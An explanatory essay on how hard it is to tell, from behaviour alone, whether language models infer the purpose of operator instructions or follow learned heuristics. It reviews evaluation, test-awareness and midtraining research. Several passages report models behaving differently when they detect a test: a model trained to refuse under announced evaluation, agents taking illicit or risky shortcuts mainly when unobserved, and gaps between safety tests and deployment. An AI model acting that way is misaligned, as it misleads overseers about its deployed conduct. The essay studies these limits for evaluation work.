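# Why behavioral tests struggle to separate intent inference from learned heuristics in language models

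## Two explanations for the same good answer

Businesses build large language models into products, such as a shop's help desk or a tutoring site, and write instructions in ordinary language to fit the model to the job. No set of instructions covers everything a customer might ask, so the model regularly gets questions the writer never thought about. Often it handles them well. This may be because it worked out what the instructions were for, or because a shortcut it learned in training happened to give the same result. These explanations can be very hard to tell apart from the model's answers alone.

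The operator is the business or developer that deploys a model in a product and instructs it, and the user is the person who talks to the model. One person can be both, like a programmer who builds an app for private use. Operators mostly give their instructions in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before any user writes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that operators often do not follow conversations as they happen, so the model usually has nobody to ask when an odd case comes up.

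Most of what operators write in system prompts is practical. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and sorted the text by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures and about 5% with safety policy. These percentages are approximate because the automatic sorting was rough (it got 35 of 48 sampled passages right), but the prompts look much more like working rules than statements of values. Prompts for narrow, single-purpose assistants averaged about 1,400 words, which is short compared with the range of things the public might type.

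Askell and colleagues concede that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and that a model that follows them rigidly can do badly where they no longer serve their goal. A rule's wording may cover a case that the operator would not have minded, or miss one that the operator would have minded a good deal. Either way, the wording does not match the purpose, meaning what the instruction is meant to achieve, whether or not anyone has stated it.

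### How an answer comes about

Intent inference means estimating an instruction's purpose from context and using that estimate to decide what to do. Both parts are necessary, because a model might be able to state a rule's purpose when asked and still respond to customers in a way that does not depend on it. To meet the definition, the model must contain information about the purpose, and its response must be one that would change if that information changed. This does not require consciousness or a humanlike grasp of business.

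A heuristic is a learned rule that links features of the input to a response without using an estimate of the purpose. People often mean heuristics when they call a model's behavior "just pattern matching", though the phrase has several other uses.

Both terms describe how a model arrives at an answer, not how good the answer is. Intent inference produces bad answers when the model's estimate of the intent is wrong, and heuristics can be sophisticated enough to produce excellent ones. For example, a model trained on thousands of customer-service transcripts may have learned that airline staff avoid predicting delays. It could then answer tactfully on an airline's website without estimating what that particular airline wants. The people who wrote the transcripts may have thought hard about their employers' reasons, but a model can learn to reproduce the results of that thinking without repeating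 it.

A model can also use both processes. It could infer the purpose of a rule about refunds and apply a shortcut to a rule about medical advice, perhaps because its training contained many near-identical examples of the medical rule. It could even use both in one response, if an alarming word in the message made it cautious and it then estimated the rule's purpose to decide how cautious to be. The question "does this model understand its instructions?" is therefore too broad. A test can at best address which process produced a given kind of response to a given kind of rule.

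### An airline's weather rule

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline whose customer-service prompt includes the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." They write that out of context, this instruction could look unjustified, or even as if it risked withholding something important. But a new employee given the same instruction by a manager would probably guess that the airline wanted to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell customers that they can't discuss the weather.

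Suppose the employee's guess is right, and the rule, shortened to "Do not discuss current weather conditions", is meant to avoid seeming to predict delays. A real airline might have a different reason, such as that its assistant has no live weather data and would give people outdated temperatures.

Suppose three assistants work under the rule. The first uses a keyword heuristic and declines whenever the message contains the word "weather". The second is a literal reader and declines any question covered by the literal meaning of the rule. The third is a purpose reader and declines whenever an answer would seem to predict a delay. They would handle five questions from passengers as follows.

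| Passenger's question | What applies | Keyword heuristic | Literal reader | Purpose reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this snowy weather make my flight arrive late? | Wording and purpose | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Is the weather warm enough today for sandals? | Wording only | Declines | Declines | Answers |
| Will tonight's flight leave on time? | Purpose only | Answers | Answers | Declines to predict |
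| Can I carry my guitar on board? | Neither | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| What is the weather usually like in Lisbon in May? | Only the keyword | Declines | Answers | Answers |

The airline wrote the rule for questions like the one about snow. That question contains the keyword and concerns current conditions, and any answer would amount to a forecast about a flight. All three assistants decline, and a supervisor reading the transcript would be equally pleased with each, so the question doesn't help distinguish them. The guitar question doesn't help either, because it has nothing to do with the rule.

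The keyword heuristic clearly fails on the question about Lisbon in May. The passenger is asking about typical spring temperatures, probably to decide what to pack. Those are not current conditions and have no bearing on whether a plane will be late. Only the assistant that reacts to the word "weather" refuses to answer. That assistant would also answer a question about snow if the passenger left out the word "weather", though a longer list of trigger words would fix this second failure.

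The literal reader gets the Lisbon case right, which takes a fair command of English, since it has to recognize that snow is weather and that a monthly average is not "current". It still uses a heuristic in the sense defined above, because it goes from the meaning of the rule's words to a response without estimating what the rule is for. Skill with language is separate from the ability to infer purpose, so a model could be very skilled with language and still not infer what a rule is for.

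The literal reader fails the airline on the question about tonight's departure. The question does not mention weather, so the rule's wording allows the assistant to say that everything looks fine, which is the kind of assurance the airline wanted to avoid. A purpose reader would point the passenger to the official flight status and decline to vouch for the departure. Even so, one such refusal would not prove much about a real model, because a model trained not to guess at things it does not know would also refuse to forecast a departure, even without the rule.

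The sandals question is a weaker test than the table suggests. Someone choosing footwear is not asking about delays, so a reader who cared only about the stipulated purpose would answer. But the operator did say not to discuss current weather, and a sensible employee might decline because the order was clear or because they were unsure of the reason for it. If the real reason were stale data, the instruction would be meant to cover questions like this one. A model that infers purposes but is unsure of its inference may therefore follow the wording and respond just as a literal reader would.

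### What developers ask for

The companies that train these models say they want more than literal obedience. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, has a section headed "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions". Under it, a model should look past the literal words of an instruction to its intent and context, and consider the plausible unstated goals of the people involved, including operators, whom OpenAI calls developers. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither operators nor users can switch it off.

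One example in that section resembles the airline's case. An operator's prompt describes the assistant as an agent for a recipe app that gives recipes and culinary advice, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The prompt doesn't forbid sports, but OpenAI wants the assistant to steer back to cooking because the request violates "the spirit of the developer's instructions".

The same rule lets the model use people's goals to interpret their requests, but not pursue those goals on its own initiative. In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a peer. The assistant can suggest what to say but must never message the peer itself. By the same reasoning, an airline's assistant that has understood the worry about delays may decline to predict one, but may not start rebooking passengers to spare the airline complaints.

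OpenAI has since put more weight on intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The stated reason is that models need to understand human intentions to use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers" and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The older recipe app example has some of the same problem. A model could decline the sports question because it estimated what the app's owner wanted, or because it had learned to turn away anything outside the topic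 named in its prompt.

Anthropic asks for much the same thing. Askell and colleagues want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who wants "a word that means happy" may well like several to choose from, while a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want the content rewritten. For operators' instructions, however, they add a policy of deference. Claude should generally follow a restrictive or unusual instruction as long as a legitimate business reason is plausible, even if it cannot think of the reason, but should give potentially more harmful instructions less benefit of the doubt. A model that simply obeys low-risk restrictions from operators will therefore refuse to discuss the weather, as the thoughtful new employee in their example does, even if the model has formed no idea about flight delays.

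These documents are evidence of what developers are aiming for, but both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

### Where the explanations part

On familiar cases, it makes little practical difference which process is at work. The airline gets a polite refusal to the snow question either way. The difference matters when a question arises that the rule's author did not foresee, because a heuristic still follows the feature it was tied to, while intent inference follows the rule's purpose. A discriminating case is a test item on which intent inference and a named heuristic predict different responses. The heuristic has to be named because an item that rules out one heuristic may not rule out another. For example, the Lisbon case separates the purpose reader from the keyword heuristic but not from the literal reader.

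Following a rule's wording faithfully can lead to a result far from its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against developers' published guidelines, using language models as judges. One OpenAI guideline told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and keep to generic advice. In one test case, the models under test gave instructions for CPR, which could save a life, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the guideline's narrow language and missed its spirit. The judges' task was to grade answers against a text, which invites literal reading, so the result does not show that the same models would treat an operator's rule this way.

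Intent inference is still not the safer choice in every setting. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, but they grant that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. An operator can find and patch the failures of a keyword heuristic. Failures can be harder to notice when a model infers the wrong purpose, because it may answer questions the operator meant to exclude and give sensible-sounding reasons for doing so.

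An operator who wants to know which kind of assistant it has will probably start with typical questions. Most of those are like the questions about the snow and the guitar, which all three assistants answer alike. Questions like the ones about the sandals, the evening departure and the trip to Lisbon tend to come later, from passengers.

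## Why success on ordinary cases settles little

When an assistant handles typical questions well, the operator learns that it is good at typical questions. What the operator learns about the process behind the answers depends on how strongly each explanation predicted them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, puts this in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

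The prior odds are the probability that the model infers intent divided by the probability that it uses a specific heuristic, both judged before the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed answer if the model infers intent, divided by its probability if the model uses the heuristic. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the updated odds after seeing the answer.

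If intent inference and the heuristic both predict a correct answer with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 1. Even a thousand correct answers would then leave the odds of intent inference over the heuristic unchanged, although the tester would learn much more about the assistant's reliability. If instead intent inference gives the right answer to an item with probability 0.9 and the heuristic with probability 0.2, each success multiplies the odds by 4.5, and five independent successes multiply them by about 1,845. A failure on such an item has a ratio of 0.1 to 0.8, so it divides the odds by eight and more than cancels one success.

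Adding more ordinary items is a poor substitute for using sharper ones. If intent inference succeeds 96% of the time and the heuristic 95%, a model that infers intent will typically get 960 of 1,000 items right and 40 wrong. The successes raise the odds that it infers intent, but the failures cancel most of that increase, and together they multiply the odds by only about three. A single success on the sharper item raises them more. The tester also has to know both success rates to within a percentage point, which is difficult when the existence of one of the processes is in dispute.

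### Items that resemble each other

The figure of 1,845 assumes that the five items are independent, meaning that under either explanation, the result on one item gives no further information about the result on the next. Real test items are rarely independent. Someone who writes five questions for the airline's weather rule may well write five variations on "will my flight leave on time?"

Suppose the heuristic's 0.2 is the probability that training gave the model a shortcut that covers all such questions, so that it gets either all five right or all five wrong. Five successes then have probability 0.2 under the heuristic explanation, compared with 0.00032 if the answers were independent. If success through intent inference is also all or nothing, with probability 0.9, five successes multiply the odds of intent inference by 4.5, the same as the first success alone.

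Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, lists independent sampling of items as one of the few conditions for a valid test that language-model researchers know well. Many benchmarks still don't meet it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 12% took all their items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27% took some. Only 17% used any random sampling, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their examples is an exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict its performance on larger numbers.

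Bean and colleagues are mainly concerned with construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with any evidence of it. A test of "understanding instructions" made up of routine customer questions may measure reliability on those questions very well and still have low construct validity.

### Heuristics proposed after the fact

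A discriminating case counts against the heuristic the tester named, but a critic can then propose another. If the keyword heuristic fails on the question about tonight's departure, the critic can suggest that the model declines whenever a message contains the word "weather" or asks whether a flight will be on time. This amended rule predicts the observed answers as well as intent inference does, so the likelihood ratio returns to 1. No finite set of results can prevent such amendments, because some rule will always fit the results, even if it is only a list of the test questions and their answers.

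A critic can replace the keyword heuristic with a rule that fits the results better, but the new rule has a lower prior probability. Suppose the tester began with even odds between intent inference and the keyword heuristic, and five independent successes raised the odds to 1,845 to 1 in favor of intent inference. The critic now offers a rule that fits all five results but would have seemed a fiftieth as probable as the keyword heuristic beforehand. The odds in favor of intent inference over this rule are 50 to 1, which is much lower than 1,845 to 1 but still not even.

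It is hard to judge how much an explanation's many special clauses should count against it. People tend to find such rules contrived, but a large network can store an enormous number of separate associations, so length alone does not make a patchwork of narrow rules improbable. It becomes improbable when nothing in training would have taught the patches. Customer-service transcripts could easily teach a model to avoid vouching for departures, but they are much less likely to teach it the right exceptions to a rule that somebody invented last week. Two careful people with different ideas of what was in the training data could therefore reach quite different odds from the same results.

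Researchers who study animal minds have had this argument for over a century. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and that he stopped tapping in response to tiny, involuntary movements of the questioner's head. Ordinary performances had not revealed this because the questioner normally knew the answer and stood where Hans could see them.

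A later dispute concerned experiments in which chimpanzees seemed to take account of what others could see. For example, a low-ranking chimpanzee would go for food hidden from a dominant rival. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that the chimpanzees could have learned how a rival acts after facing food, without any notion that the rival sees it. Facing and seeing nearly always go together, so such experiments fit both explanations.

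The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to test whether chimpanzees understand seeing or only follow learned rules about behavior, which Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk developed. The chimpanzee first wears two pairs of goggles that differ in color, and discovers that it can see through only one of them. It then chooses which of two people to beg from, each wearing one of the pairs. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone act while wearing the goggles, so it can't choose using rules about other people's behavior, but it can use its own experience of seeing. The philosopher Robert Lurz argued that a chimpanzee could still pass by registering which goggles block a direct line from face to object, without any concept of seeing. The test doesn't rule out that explanation, but it is more specific than the one Povinelli started with, and the critic has to argue for it.

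### Two agents with the same record

More observations may not resolve these difficulties. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked which of an agent's choices in one environment an observer could predict from complete data on its behaviour in a different one.

In this setup, the agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, including the effects of its own decisions. It picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The agent is also assumed to be "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are exactly right in the environment where the observer has watched it.

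In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and tries to make good outcomes as common as possible. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and on hidden traits that divide patients into five equally common types. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that the AI might have, which give the following results for each type.

| Patient type | Usual blood-pressure value | Good outcome under A / B, usually (both models) | Value held at 1, first model: A / B | Value held at 1, second model: A / B |
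|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Good outcomes | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

In the usual environment, the two world models agree about every type of patient, and an AI with either one would prefer treatment B. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds the blood-pressure value at 1. For these patients, the AI will still choose B if it has the first world model but will choose A if it has the second, and its record doesn't show which one it has.

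The world models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5. These patients' blood-pressure value was always 0, so nobody saw how either treatment works for them when the value is 1. Each model fills in the missing cases differently.

Theorem 1 in the paper establishes how much an observer can still conclude when an intervention fixes a variable at a known value. The method is to compare the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. For treatment B, the worst case counts only the successes already on record among patients whose value was 1, which make up 40% of all patients. The best case for treatment A takes its recorded successes at that value, 20%, and adds all of the 60% of patients whom nobody has observed at that value, for a total of 80%. B's lead over A could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The same calculation for A's lead over B gives 0.2 − 1.0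 = −0.8. A positive figure would have ruled out one treatment as the AI's choice. Both figures are negative, so the observer cannot exclude either. (The full theorem also covers an agent that sees some facts about the patient before choosing, which makes the formula longer but leaves the idea the same.)

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever no decision comes out ahead in the worst case, one can construct two world models that fit all the data and lead to different choices. Behavior can still be useful evidence under the theorem. If 90% of patients already had a value of 1, and B helped 80% of them and A helped 30%, B's worst case would be 72% and A's best case 37%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Data from several environments also narrow the range. But Theorem 3 covers an agent that knows something about blood pressure has changed but not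 what, and in that case no amount of earlier behavior rules out any decision.

Most of the assumptions favor the observer, who sees the results of every possible decision and knows exactly what the AI is trying to maximize. When Bellot and colleagues relaxed these assumptions, the bounds loosened. Allowing the AI's beliefs to be slightly wrong moved the two worst cases from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues something that is only correlated with the recorded outcome, the figures depend on how close the correlation is. If the relationship is unknown, they fall to −1, which means the data provide no information about the choice.

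Both AIs in this example reason from a world model to a goal, so neither is a heuristic in the sense that matters for language models. The limit therefore holds even when the observer can assume that the AI reasons. An observer who must also consider agents without a world model has to rule out more candidates with the same data.

The paper gets closer to intent when it asks whether an AI "intends" to be fair. It defines an AI as intending to be fair if the AI's own world model predicts that a person would have the same utility had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that perfect fairness in this sense is compatible with any observed behavior, so behavior alone can never show that an AI intends to be unfair. They do derive informative bounds on how much harm an AI expects its decisions to cause, so how much behavior reveals about what produced it depends on the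 question.

These are all worst-case results, in which every world model that fits the data counts equally, however contrived. A doctor might find the second medical model far-fetched, for example. Someone with good reason to think one model more probable can still make a sensible prediction, but that reason must come from something other than the recorded behavior.

### When the model can tell it is a test

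Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, presents a related theorem about alignment tests, which try to establish whether a model is disposed to follow the norms its developers intended. The theorem assumes that testers observe a finite set of interactions, that models may react to signals that they are being tested, and that two possible policies agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can tell the two policies apart.

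The conclusion nearly restates the third assumption. The proof barely uses the second assumption, since it needs only that the policies agree throughout the test, whatever signals are present. A keyword heuristic tested only on questions about snow and guitars meets this condition even though it cannot recognize a test. Santos-Grueiro accepts that finite testing is enough for such policies to exist. So the basic result would hold even if no model ever knew it was being evaluated.

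If a model can't distinguish tests from real use, testers can fairly estimate its success rate in deployment by drawing questions at random from real traffic. A model that can distinguish them might answer the same question differently for a customer, so this estimate could be wrong. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, the bridge always had blue guardrails. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while the other avoided it only where it detected plenty of guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs, each failed about 0.01% of the time. In a deployment setting where half the layouts had no guardrails, the first agent failed 0.02% of the time and the second failed 48% of the time.

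In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to print a refusal label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a compliance label when it announced deployment. The model did this perfectly on new user questions as long as the system prompts kept the wording from training. With 2,880 reworded prompts, it printed no valid label about two-thirds of the time, and all but one of the valid labels were refusals, whichever setting the prompt described. The model had learned to react to certain phrases rather than to their meaning. The experiment shows that a model can switch behavior on cue when trained to do so, but not how often ordinary training produces such a switch.

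The paper also derives a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between tests and deployment. The less information the input carries about whether the model is being tested, the lower the limit. But the limit is loose. An input with only about 1.4% of the information needed to identify a test with certainty would still allow a difference of up to 14 percentage points in how often the model gives some response. Removing the information entirely would make test results representative of deployment, but it would not reveal the process behind them, since a heuristic that works in both settings would still look like intent inference.

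Current models can recognize tests to some extent. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark does not measure whether models act on this ability.

The evidence on whether models act on the belief that they are being tested is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. On the forum LessWrong,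 peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported that adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took illicit shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The author ran the experiment in a couple of days, chose that line because it had been the most telling change to the prompt in earlier tests, and calls the finding very tentative.

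The result from Hsu and Arnesen is a particular problem for tests of intent inference, because a model that estimates what people want may also estimate what a tester wants. Its answer to an odd question about sandals could then reflect its guess about the test's purpose more than its reading of the airline's rule. Testers can reduce this risk by making their items resemble real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that starts, partly for this reason, from real conversations with identifying details removed. But real traffic consists mostly of ordinary cases, so a tester who samples from it faithfully will get few items that distinguish intent inference from learned heuristics.

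### Predicting many answers from one belief

Another approach is to test whether assuming a mental state helps predict many answers, rather than whether a single answer reveals one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from some of a model's responses to a case and tested whether it could predict the model's other responses to the same case. They interpret the number as the model's degree of belief that something is true.

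The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model saw a patient's profile and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social-science experiment and had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

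Each case came with 16 prompts. The model had to estimate a probability in three of them and make a plain decision in one, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 posed the same decision with explicit stakes, in three framings. For example, the stakes could be framed as a threshold, a bet, or a comparison of errors: screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of disease; gain two points for screening a patient who has the disease and lose one otherwise; or treat missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy person. These three versions are equivalent, so an agent that held a belief and maximized its expected gains would make the same decision in each.

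One number can encode any pattern of answers if the formula linking the number to the answers is flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only simple curves, in which a stronger belief always makes a given action more likely. They fitted the curves on some of the cases and tested them on cases they had set aside. In those cases, they inferred the belief from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and inferred it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

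For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two underlying numbers or more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions. In a harder test, the researchers predicted decisions in a framing, a domain, or both that they had not used for fitting. Ranking remained almost perfect for the strongest models, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models' decisions also tended to shift with the framing, for example by accepting a bet only at a higher probability, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

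These results are strong evidence against the heuristic explanation that a model has a separate habit for each type of prompt. Sixteen unrelated habits would be unlikely to produce answers that fit a single scale, especially in a framing left out of the fitting. The evidence is much weaker against a single shortcut behind every answer. A model could score patients on age and high blood pressure alone, use that score for all 16 prompts, and appear just as coherent. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also warn that whatever produces the answers may work quite differently from human belief.

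Their subject also differs from intent inference. The inferred belief concerns a fact about the case, such as whether the patient is ill, and most of the decision prompts spelled out the stakes, so the models did not have to work out an unstated purpose. A comparable study of the airline's rule would use some of a model's answers to estimate a single number for how far the model interprets the rule as being about delays, then check whether that number predicts its answers to other passengers. The method seems to allow this, though a rule could have many possible purposes, which would be harder to place on a single scale than the probability of kidney disease.

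The weight that predictive success deserves also depends on what a claim about a model's abilities means. Freiesleben compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology. On the causal account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the way people interpret and use the scores. On the nomological account, an attribute gets its meaning from its relations to other attributes and to performance on tasks, and a test is valid if its scores fit that network of relations. Freiesleben recommends the nomological account for language models, partly because it is hard to show that something like "reasoning" exists inside them as a distinct cause.

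That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether "belief" is a useful word for predicting what a model will do, and the strongest models in the study by Smolin and Wilder do well by it. The claim that a model infers intent is more demanding, because it requires the model's response to depend on its estimate of the purpose. Well-predicted answers can make this dependence more probable, but a direct test would have to change the estimate and see whether the response changes too.

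## Testing rules of a kind left out of training

A developer can change a model's estimate of a purpose by changing its training. The developer can teach the purpose to one model but not to another, and demonstrate the same few rules to both. The developer can then test both models on a held-out rule, which serves the same purpose but which the developer never demonstrated in the training stage under study.

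Suppose the airline doesn't want its assistant to discuss weather, air traffic or crew shortages, because discussing any of them could seem like predicting delays. A developer trains a model on documents that explain this worry and on sample conversations where an assistant declines questions about weather and air traffic. A passenger then asks whether the airline is short of pilots today. The aim of not seeming to predict delays gives the model a reason to decline, but a shortcut tied to weather or air traffic doesn't cover the question.

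The system prompt for this test must leave out the rule about crew shortages, because a model that follows instructions literally could otherwise pass by obeying it. The test also needs the second model as a control, trained on the same conversations but without the text about the worry over delays. If the control declines just as often, the conversations were enough to produce the behavior, perhaps because they taught a general habit of not discussing the airline's operations.

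### How new is the test?

A test item that a model has "never seen" can be new in its wording, in the situation it describes, or in the type of rule it requires. Success on each kind of new item is evidence against different shortcuts.

| What is new | Example | Shortcut it can expose | Shortcut that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Is it tipping down at the airport?" | Reacting to phrases from the sample conversations | Declining anything about current weather |
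| Situation | A passenger asks about fog while claiming a refund for a missed connection | Declining only in the kind of conversation that the samples showed | Declining anything about current weather |
| Type of rule | A passenger asks about a shortage of pilots | Any habit specific to weather or air traffic | Declining anything about the airline's operations |

Success on familiar types of constraint is a poor guide to success on new ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied simple constraints that software can check, such as "only answer with yes or no". Many models scored above 80% on a popular test with 25 types of constraint, but leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on 58 new types. Those scores are now old, but the study's training experiments show a similar gap. Training one small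 model on the 25 familiar types and 29 others raised its score from 81% to 92% on the popular test, and from 26% to 45% on the 58 types that were not in its training.

Models could do worse even when only the numbers in a rule were new. Those trained on one range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did consistently worse on another, such as 1 to 20, than models trained on the range being tested.

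*VerIF* (2025) reports that a model trained on five types of constraint also improved on most of the other types tested, though by less than on those five. But a limit on the number of sentences, for example, has no unstated purpose to infer, so a model that only follows instructions literally could improve in the same way.

*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) tests several levels of novelty in one suite. The model had to choose an action under a rule, such as denying a request that arrived after a deadline. After training on synthetic rules, it could handle new wordings. When two versions of a case differed in a fact that changed the correct action, it got both right 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the baseline. It succeeded only partly on types of rule that were absent from training. The paper does not call this rule-following, because the model might have learned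 a procedure for each template instead of using the rule it was given.

### A clerk with two possible motives

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested held-out rules on a larger scale. Language models usually begin with pretraining, where they learn to continue enormous amounts of text, and are later trained to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Midtraining comes between these stages and continues pretraining on selected documents. In alignment midtraining, the documents describe how an AI should behave, in the hope that the model will apply what it reads to situations where nobody has demonstrated the right behavior.

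The experiment used an invented shipping trade called Dispatch, in which the model is a clerk who assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk sees each crew's skill rating, specialties, recent workload and price. Its motive is either Coin, which means choosing the cheapest crew, or Charter, which means following a set of rules, loosely based on egalitarian principles, that never mention cost.

Under the Charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs this week, and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last assignment, then to the one with the most deferrals this quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank.

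Training had three stages:

1. **Midtraining.** One model read synthetic documents, such as memos and blog posts, about AI clerks who follow the Charter. Another read about clerks who maximize profit. Both sets were mixed equally with ordinary text, and a control model read only ordinary text.
2. **Instruction training.** All the models learned to follow instructions in conversation.
3. **Sample assignments.** The models trained on 8,192 examples of a clerk choosing a crew.

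In the main experiment, the sample assignments were ambiguous because both motives led to the same choice. For example, one run has a difficulty of 4 and needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill rating of 5, and none of the other four crews is above 3. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins, with the next cheapest crew at 510, so a clerk with either motive would send Kest.

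Baines and colleagues then tested the models on runs where the motives favored different crews. In GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they used, the version trained on documents about the Charter chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, while the version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both versions were trained on the same sample assignments, so the difference came from the documents. The effect was weaker in two smaller models and absent in the smallest, which had 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

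This result is strong evidence that what a model has read about a motive can determine how it generalizes from ambiguous examples. It is weaker evidence of intent inference, because each "motive" is also a procedure. A model could learn from the documents to add up the fees, or to work through the Charter's checklist, without inferring the purpose of either procedure. The sample assignments contained no system prompts, so the experiment did not test how a model interprets an operator's instructions.

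### A few contrary examples

The documents had much less influence once a few of the sample assignments favored the other motive. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the clerk acted on the one opposed to the documents. The Charter model's choice of the Charter's crew fell from 90% to 13%, and the Coin model's choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

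The full results for GLM-4.5-Air include the control model. Each cell gives the percentage of choices for the Charter's crew, then the percentage for the cheapest crew. The rest were for other crews or were unreadable.

| Documents in midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favor Coin | 2% favor Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Ordinary text only | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
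| Coin | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The documents still had some effect. When 2% of the examples favored the Charter, the control chose the Charter's crew 77% of the time, but the model given the documents about profit chose it only 38%. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions, but that model still picked the cheapest crew slightly more often.

Only 164 of the examples, about 2%, contained any information about which motive the clerk should have, and they all pointed to the same one. An ideal reasoner trying to work out what its trainers wanted would pay close attention to those examples, so the models' large response to them doesn't show that they had learned the motives only superficially. Intent inference would predict that response, but we would also expect it from a model that simply adjusts its habits to fit the data. The result is more useful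 as a practical warning, because a developer who has taught a model a purpose in documents cannot count on the model to keep it after a small number of mistaken demonstrations.

There is also evidence that training a model on documents about its behavioral guidelines can partly protect it against later training examples that oppose them. In a replication of an earlier midtraining method, Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on examples of which 2% opposed its guidelines. Its rate of misaligned behavior was 31% if it had first been trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. With no opposing examples, the rate for the version trained on the documents was about 6%.

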